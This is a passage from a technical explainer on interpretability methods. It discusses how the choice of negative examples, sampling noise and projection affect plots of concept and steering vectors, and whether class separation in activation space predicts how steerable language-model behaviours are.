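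Trying several fitting methods doesn't help with this. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, FastCAV gives half the difference between their means, and ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights) approaches the same direction when the penalty is large. Plots made with the difference of means, FastCAV and ridge regression would then agree because the three calculations are nearly the same.

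The choice of negatives can produce clusters on its own. Suppose that the average activations for 16 concepts are all one unit long and at right angles to one another, so the network treats no two of them as related. A researcher fits four of the concepts against one set of negatives, whose average *m* is also one unit long and at right angles to the rest. For two of these concepts, with averages *p* and *q*,

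(*p* − *m*)·(*q* − *m*) = *m*·*m* = 1

and each difference has a squared length of 2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If every category has its own set of negatives, the similarity is 0.5 within categories and 0 between them. PCA then puts each category's four concepts on a single spot, and the two components explain 37% of the variance instead of 13%. The plot looks like a tidy map of meaning, but the groups record only which concepts shared negatives.

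In the study by Zhao and colleagues, each category had its own negatives. For "football match", the prompt asked for paragraphs about sports events that had nothing to do with football. The appendix prints one randomly picked text for each prompt. The four negative examples for the sports concepts describe three marathons and a badminton tournament troubled by bad weather, a shortage of water or a dispute over officiating. The four positive examples describe excitement and cheering crowds. If the other texts are similar, all four sports vectors point partly from gloomy reports to cheerful ones, and they would be close together even if the models represented tennis and motor racing as unrelated. Sport was the category with very high internal similarity in every model. Eight texts out of 40,000 are weak evidence, but the prompts for places had a comparable flaw. They limited the positive texts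 to 30 words and listed what to mention, while the negatives were paragraphs without these constraints.

The remedy is to fit all the concepts against one common pool of negatives. Every vector then contains the same −*m*, which PCA removes when it subtracts the average. Cosine similarities still include it, so unrelated concepts would have similarities of 0.5. A researcher who uses a common pool should also subtract the average vector before computing cosine similarities.

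### How much a vector moves between fits

Even with the right kind of negatives, a CAV depends on which examples are sampled. The 1/*N* result by Wenkmann and Garreau describes how much the CAV varies when only the *N* random examples change. For a logistic regression CAV β_N that converges to a limit β_∞, they prove that √*N*(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. For the difference of means, the total variance is exactly tr(Σ₁)/*N*, where tr sums the variances of the individual dimensions. This is the first term of the covariance formula above.

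They checked the result with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, computing 50 CAVs at each of several values of *N* from 10 to 300. To each set of measurements they fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is variation that more examples don't remove. For three texture concepts in an early layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the curves were:

| Method | Fitted variance | Reduction from *N* = 10 to *N* = 300 |
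|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 21 times |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 7 times |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 1.6 times |

Exact 1/*N* scaling would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes fairly close, while the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, barely improves. Its training is random, which may be why it levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend averaging several smaller runs. The score depends only on whether each input's derivative is positive, and derivatives near zero can change sign however precise the vector is.

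Broden, a widely used collection of labelled visual concepts, averages only about 50 examples per concept. With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives of similar variability, the positives account for 99% of the variance under the covariance formula. Someone who redraws only the negatives would see a cloud about a tenth of the right width and conclude that the vector is very stable.

The earlier example with noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and true averages 6 apart, shows how unequal the points in one plot can be:

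| Examples per class | Length of the fitted vector | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 7.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A researcher can measure the last column without knowing the true direction, and its square root gives the column before it. The vectors' lengths affect PCA. If 15 concepts have 5,000 examples per class and the sixteenth has 50, the sixteenth vector is more than twice as long as the others, and almost all of the extra length is noise. It will dominate the first component. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 prevents this, but the poorly fitted concept then tends to land near the middle of the plot, because most of its length is in directions the plot doesn't show. It may then look mildly related to all the other concepts.

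### Several clusters inside one concept

By the formulas above, the scatter between repeated fits shrinks towards zero as each fit uses more examples, however varied the concept is. The scatter therefore doesn't measure a concept's facets, even though Zhao and colleagues motivate their distribution by suggesting that a concept may have many.

Suppose half of the cars in a dataset are near and half are distant, and a network places the near ones at +3 and the distant ones at −3 along some axis. A difference of means fitted to 100 cars lies at their average on this axis, which is close to 0 and varies from fit to fit with a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3. A thousand such fits form one compact cloud around 0, where there are no cars. One has to look at individual images to find the two groups.

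*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) fits a separate concept vector to every image. This requires knowing which pixels belong to the concept. A layer of an image network produces a stack of maps, each recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the image. The method looks for one weight per map, so that the weighted sum is high on the concept, such as a car, and low on everything else. The list of weights is the local concept embedding. Unlike the embeddings in a concept embedding model, it comes from a network not trained on concepts.

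The researchers fitted these vectors in six networks, using over 3,000 outlined objects from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, along with two smaller datasets. The vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In one deep layer of the object detector DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and one cluster mixed bears with capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training. Fitting a vector to as few as 50 to 100 images averaged out the smaller groups, consistent with the arithmetic above.

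Their scatter plots use UMAP, with all the problems described earlier, and the researchers find clusters by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the two-dimensional map. The evidence for the three groups of cars is better because it comes from repeatedly merging the most similar vectors in the full space. But this method always returns a tree of groups, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut it. They then averaged the vectors in each group and used the averages to mark cars in images, which shows that the groups carry usable information about cars.

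Each vector separates an object from the background of its own image, so a cluster may reflect roads and car parks as much as cars. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this as useful for finding background bias, but a cluster doesn't necessarily correspond to a kind of car. Concepts can also overlap because of the annotations. If one annotator labels a vehicle "car" and another labels it "truck", the two vectors will be nearly identical even if the network distinguishes cars from trucks perfectly.

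The method finds outliers by adding up the distances from one vector to all the others for the same concept. A high total may indicate an unusual pose, a strange background, a wrong label or a failed fit. In the three convolutional networks, the area that the fitted vector marked typically overlapped the true outline by 55 to 70% (shared area divided by combined area). With the recommended settings, the fit failed completely on at most about 5% of images in every layer but one, where it failed on 22%. Checking how well an outlier's vector reproduces the outline helps to rule out a failed fit before interpreting the outlier.

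### Comparing fitted vectors with known directions

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) compares concept vectors with ground-truth directions, whereas the checks so far compare vectors with one another. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes a trained network, fits a direction for each named concept, and trains a new classifier that receives only the scores along these directions. The researchers used synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they know every concept label and can compute a ground-truth direction.

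They fitted the directions in several ways. One used abstract patterns with the same colours and textures as the shapes. Others used the task's own images, labelled by either CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, or Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for objects named in text. They measured task accuracy both with the trained classifier and with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

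| Examples and labels used to fit the directions | Cosine with true direction | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels with 25% random noise | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
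| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so we can't use its accuracy to judge the directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were about as accurate as bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. This is because the scores don't have to be meaningful if the classifier can recover the original activations from them. Suppose the activation vectors *a* all lie in the same *m*-dimensional subspace, so that *a* = *Uz*, where *U* is a fixed matrix and *z* is a list of *m* numbers. The scores along *K* random directions, the rows of a matrix *P*, are then *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, the scores almost certainly determine *z*, so a linear classifier can use them to reproduce the original network's answer.

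The Grounding DINO row shows a similar weakness in concept accuracy. The detector often missed concepts that were present. When a concept is absent from most images, answering "absent" nearly every time gives a respectable accuracy, but it leaves the fixed rule with almost no detected concepts to use. The rule got 4% right, compared with about 3% for guessing.

The row with random label noise poses the biggest problem for plots of concept vectors, because its directions are nearly orthogonal to the true ones yet classify 98% of the concept labels correctly. Schmalwasser and colleagues use the row to show that random label errors average out, whereas errors that correlate with the activations do not. That explains the high accuracy but not the low cosine similarity. The similarity may be low because activations hardly vary along many directions in the space, so a fitted vector can have large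 components along those directions without affecting its scores.

Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.001 along another. The vectors *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 50) have a cosine similarity of 0.02. The correlation between the scores they give to inputs is

*v*ᵀ*Cw* / √(*v*ᵀ*Cv* · *w*ᵀ*Cw*)

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations. Here it is 100/√(100 × 102.5), or 0.99. In a plot of concept vectors, *v* and *w* would look like unrelated concepts, although they rank inputs almost identically. For questions about which concepts a network treats alike, the correlation of scores is therefore often a better measure of similarity than the cosine.

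A high cosine with the true directions doesn't guarantee accurate concept labels either. Directions fitted to one set of images with several objects had a cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, but only 70% of the concept labels they gave on the task images were correct. The fixed rule still reached 99% with the same directions, so presumably the directions were fine and the errors came from a misplaced cut-off between "present" and "absent", which a plot of vectors doesn't show.

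Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a way to check concept vectors from one image collection before using them on another, without concept labels for the new images. They train a classifier on activations to tell the two collections apart. If its error rate is ε, they compute 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the collections are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier never errs. Across pairs of their synthetic datasets, this number correlated at over 0.9 with how badly the concept vectors performed on the new images.

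### Drawing the uncertainty

A plot of concept vectors can show how much to trust each point if every concept is fitted many times, with new positives and new negatives drawn each time. PCA on the concepts' average vectors gives a fixed set of axes, and all the separate fits are projected onto them. Each concept then appears as a cloud instead of a dot. If two clouds overlap, the data don't determine the two concepts' relative positions in the plot.

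The cloud alone can be badly misleading, because most of the scatter lies in directions the plot doesn't show. In the example with 50 examples per class, independent fits vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2 along any one axis, while the true vector is 6 units long. The cloud would look like a small speck, even though two fits have a cosine similarity of just 0.18. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so real clouds will be wider than this, but they still omit any scatter outside the two plotted axes. Plots should therefore show the average cosine similarity between fits, computed in the full space, beside each cloud. Where there are enough examples, each fit should use a separate set, since shared examples make the vectors more similar.

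The other number to print is held-out accuracy, measured on the kind of input that the vector is meant for. The directions fitted to abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other abstract patterns but only 77% accurate on the task images, a drop that testing on abstract patterns alone would have missed. A concept can have high accuracy but a low cosine between fits, which can happen when many different directions classify the examples well. Its position in the plot then means little, and the correlation between scores is a better way to identify related concepts.

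Resampling examples from the same pool cannot reveal a flaw in the pool. The sports vectors could have tight clouds and high held-out accuracy even if they separated cheerful reports from gloomy ones rather than identifying the sport. A second cloud for each concept, fitted against a different kind of negative example, would reveal this problem. For "football match", the new negatives could be enthusiastic reports of other sports. If the second cloud is far from the first, the distance between them is a better estimate of the uncertainty than the width of either.

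## Whether visible separation predicts successful steering

Researchers sometimes expect a direction that separates examples clearly in a plot to also change a model's behaviour. For example, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) supports its steering method with a PCA plot in which a language model's activations form separate clusters for successful and failed attempts at tasks in a text-based game. Researchers can test such a direction more directly by adding it to the model's activations and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Studies that compare many behaviours have produced conflicting results on whether better separation goes with better steering.

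### Building a steering vector and measuring its effect

Braun and colleagues give an example question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. They append the letter of the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the letter of the patient answer to another. They record the activation at that letter in both copies, subtract the patient one from the impatient one, and average the differences over 250 questions. This average is the steering vector *s* for short-sightedness, which equals the difference of means. To steer the model, they add λ*s* to its activations at the same layer while it answers new questions. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes towards the patient answer.

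To measure the effect, they use logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

margin = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

The margin is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The researchers average it over 500 held-out questions at each of seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. If the average margin were −2 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1, the slope would be 2.5, and each added copy of the vector would typically multiply the odds of the impatient answer by about 12 (*e*²·⁵).

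Steering can fail on some questions even when the average is good. If seven questions out of ten shift by +2 and the other three by −1, the average shift is still +1.1. Braun and colleagues therefore also measure the share of questions that steering moves the wrong way.

### The normalised plot

To see whether the two classes separate along the steering vector, Braun and colleagues give each activation *a* the position

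κ = 2(*a* − μ)·*s* / ‖*s*‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the class means. This is the rescaling described earlier, which puts the means at +1 and −1. The discriminability index *d*′ measures how large the gap is relative to the scatter:

*d*′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Two made-up behaviours show how far this can differ from the size of the gap:

| Behaviour | Gap between means | Standard deviation | Standard deviation in the normalised plot | *d*′ | Errors of a threshold midway |
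|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 31% |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.003% |

The gap for A is five times as large, but its two groups overlap heavily, while those for B hardly overlap at all.

A little algebra shows why neither number has to predict steerability. Let *g* be the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation, meaning the direction in which a small step raises the margin fastest. For small λ, adding λ*s* changes the margin by about λ*g*·*s*, so

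slope ≈ *g*·*s* = ‖*g*‖ ‖*s*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between *g* and *s*. The slope depends on how sensitive the later layers are, how long the vector is and how well it lines up with what those layers respond to. The normalised plot shows none of these, because rescaling removes the length of *s*, and *g* depends on layers after the plotted one. If *d*′ predicts steerability, this has to come from how trained models happen to represent behaviours.

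### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 at layer 13 of 32, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on personality, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviours. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), describes the work in more detail. It is not an independent replication, because it has the same author, model, layer and datasets.

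Across the 36 datasets, *d*′ correlated significantly with the steerability ranking, the average shift in the margin and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The activations form two tight groups for the most steerable behaviours and overlapping groups for the least steerable. The researchers computed *d*′ on the same activations they used to fit the vector, which inflates it. But they measured steering on other questions, so overfitting alone is unlikely to have produced the correlation.

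Braun also measured separation along the directions found by linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. Even the least steerable behaviours separated with little or no overlap along these directions. This was expected, because he fitted the directions to the same 1,000 activations he plotted, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. He concludes that separation predicts steerability regardless of the projection. His results do not fully support this, since *d*′ along the linear discriminant did not correlate significantly with *d*′ along the difference of means.

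The other predictor was agreement between pairs. The researchers measured it by computing the cosine similarity between the activation difference for each question's pair and the steering vector, then averaging over questions. When agreement was higher, shifts were larger and fewer questions moved the wrong way.

The thesis also shows how low this agreement is by comparing the lengths of the single differences with the length of their average, the steering vector *s*. The single differences were about twice as long as *s* for the most steerable datasets and over four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have length *L*, their average cosine with *s* is ‖*s*‖/*L*, because their projections onto *s* average to ‖*s*‖. This gives a cosine of about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable, or angles of about 60 and over 75 degrees, so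 a typical difference points well away from *s* even in the most steerable datasets.

Raising the agreement did not improve steering, however. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. Some added an instruction or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one prompt and discouraged it in the other. These additions made the pair differences agree much more closely, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. A likely reason is that every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, which raises the agreement whether or not it affects the answer. (The test questions resembled the simplest prompts most closely, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.)

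### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between separation and steering. They tested 50 behaviours, spanning personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, personas such as pirates, style rules, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that don't, combined each prompt with 20 questions, and computed the difference of means at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model then wrote free text while being steered, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the behaviour.

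The separation between positive and negative examples did not correlate significantly with the average trait score (correlation −0.045, rank correlation −0.122). With 50 behaviours, an observed correlation of −0.045 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

The paper describes its measure of separation in two incompatible ways. One passage defines it as the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples. In the description of the statistical test, it is a difference in trait expression, which would mean a difference between the judge's scores for the texts used to compute the vector. If the second description is correct, the study did not test the geometry of the activations.

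Even under the first interpretation, the length of the activation difference does not reliably predict steering success, because sampling noise makes a fitted vector longer. When Bas and Novak used more examples, the raw activation difference shrank while steering improved.

### Six models and four measures of separation

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their 38 datasets cover personas (26, from the same collection as those of Braun and colleagues), truthfulness (five) and safety (seven). They fitted steering vectors on half of each dataset and measured the slope on the other half, treating each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

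Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖*s*‖² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

The total variance is the sum over all dimensions, so the SNR also depends on scatter that the normalised plot doesn't show. Suppose two datasets in 4,096 dimensions both have a gap of 6 and a variance of 1 along the steering vector. The first also has a variance of 1 in every other direction, while the second has a variance of 0.01 in those directions. Both have a *d*′ of 6 and identical normalised plots, but their SNRs are about 0.004 and 0.43.

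The other three measures were the agreement between pairs, manifold capacity (based on how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two clouds linearly separable) and intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions in which the pair differences effectively vary). The correlations with steerability, pooled over the six models, were:

| Measure | Comparing datasets at the same layer | Comparing layers for the same dataset |
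|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between pairs | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The first column of figures applies to choosing among behaviours, and the second to choosing a layer at which to steer. The SNR's rank correlation was lower for layers (0.56) than for behaviours (0.72). In most of the models, correlations were at least as high on the truthfulness and safety datasets as on the persona datasets, so the relation isn't limited to the collection that Braun and colleagues used.

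### Whether the choice of measure explains the disagreement

The obvious explanation for the conflict is that Bas and Novak measured the gap, while the others measured the gap relative to the spread. Bhattarai and Alhanai provide a partial test, because they also correlated the squared gap alone with steerability on the persona datasets:

| Model | Squared gap, linear correlation | Squared gap, rank correlation | SNR, linear correlation | SNR, rank correlation |
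|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the squared gap has a linear correlation of −0.03 with steerability, close to their −0.045. Dividing the squared gap by the spread raises the correlation to 0.70. On this evidence alone, we could conclude that the two studies agree and merely measured different things.

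The rank correlations don't fit that conclusion. The squared gap has a rank correlation of 0.49 with steerability in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Bas and Novak found −0.122. A few extreme values probably hide this relation in the linear correlation. They may come from late layers, where activations tend to have larger norms, but Bas and Novak used only one layer. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the gap alone predicts steerability fairly well, and in Qwen 3 4B it does at least as well as the SNR. The difference between gap and SNR therefore explains at most part of the conflict.

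Differences in scoring probably matter as much. Steerability is a slope per copy of the vector, so by the formula above, a longer vector gets a steeper slope, all else being equal. Bas and Novak scored free text at multipliers from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression rises, peaks at a low or moderate strength and then falls, while coherence drops throughout. Suppose expression always peaks when λ‖*s*‖ reaches 8. A vector of length 1 peaks at λ = 8, and one of length 4 peaks at λ = 2 and overshoots at most of the strengths tested. The longer vector would have four times the slope, the same best score, and probably a worse average over the range. A large gap could therefore raise steerability but lower the average score.

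The mix of behaviours is another likely cause. Bas and Novak's model scored 90.8 for personality traits when steered and 87.9 when asked to adopt the trait. For public figures, it scored 51.4 when steered and 89.1 when asked. They suggest that adding a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. If so, equally large separations would lead to different steering results for traits and public figures, and pooling the two could hide a relation that holds within each kind. The multiple-choice studies avoid this problem because the model only has to choose between two given answers.

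The model is the least likely cause, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and got opposite results. To separate the other causes, a researcher could compute the gap, *d*′ and SNR for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours and score the same vectors both by slope and by a judge. None of these studies did this.

### Why separation might go with steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that a high SNR means the steering vector has recovered the model's true direction for the behaviour. They tested this with artificial activations, each a mixture of a known target direction and many background directions. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the fitted vector and the true direction.

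Most of this result follows from arithmetic. In their set-up the background has the same distribution in both classes, so only sampling noise can pull the fitted vector away from the truth. With *n* examples per class, its cosine with the true direction is then roughly

√(1 − 1/(*n* × SNR))

With the 400 pairs they used, an SNR of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.05 gives 0.97. But sampling noise is probably already small in real datasets of several hundred pairs, since Braun and colleagues found that vectors fitted to 200 to 500 examples are nearly identical. The larger danger in those datasets is a second feature that differs between the classes, such as sentence length between true and false statements. Such a feature is counted as signal in the SNR.

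Braun suggests that steering works when the model represents a behaviour along a single consistent direction, which would produce both high agreement and clear separation in the plot. He acknowledges that his correlations can't establish this. Steering would also require later layers to respond to that direction, which none of the separation measures tests.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measures how often the model's final output step gives the right next word when applied directly to an earlier layer's activations. Across 24 closely matched pairs of concepts, the peak value of this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. Across five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant, which supports the idea that mixing kinds of behaviour can hide a relation.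 Another limit is that the measure peaked between layers 25 and 31 for those tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai found that average steerability in the same model peaked at layer 13.

Separation is also a poor guide when choosing between several directions for the same concept. In two papers, the direction that separated the classes best was not the one that steered best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with the best ones for steering them. They differed in all three models tested, and the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions, such as a request for both bulleted and numbered lists. The difference of means separated the classes best but reached only 0.156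 on the paper's measure of steering success, while the average of four probes reached 0.530. The two papers' results differ on which kind of direction steers better.

### From many datasets to one vector or one input

A correlation of 0.7 across datasets helps decide which behaviours to try first, but the steerability of any one behaviour remains quite uncertain. If SNR and steerability are normally distributed with this correlation, the behaviour with the higher SNR is also the more steerable one in about 75% of random pairs. A behaviour whose SNR is one standard deviation above average still has about a one in six chance of below-average steerability. These figures apply to new behaviours of the same kind, with vectors built and scored in the same way.

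The correlation also does not show how making the plot cleaner would affect steering. The contrasting instructions in Braun and colleagues' prompts increased agreement between pairs without improving steering. Removing difficult examples from a dataset might similarly raise *d*′ without much changing the model's response to the vector.

The evidence is weaker still for a single input. Steering moved roughly a third of all test questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. Which datasets were steerable was largely consistent across prompt types, but which questions were steerable was much less so. For some pairs of prompt types, the questions that one vector steered best tended to be those the other steered worst.

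*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested individual inputs, using medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe could distinguish these failures from other errors, but none of the 29 steering configurations improved accuracy. The probe's confidence about a question had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering on it. This is a hard case, because the probe was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and repairing a chain of reasoning takes more than shifting a preference between two letters. The probe was still useful for deciding when not to trust an answer, and did better at this than the five other uncertainty measures Liu tried.
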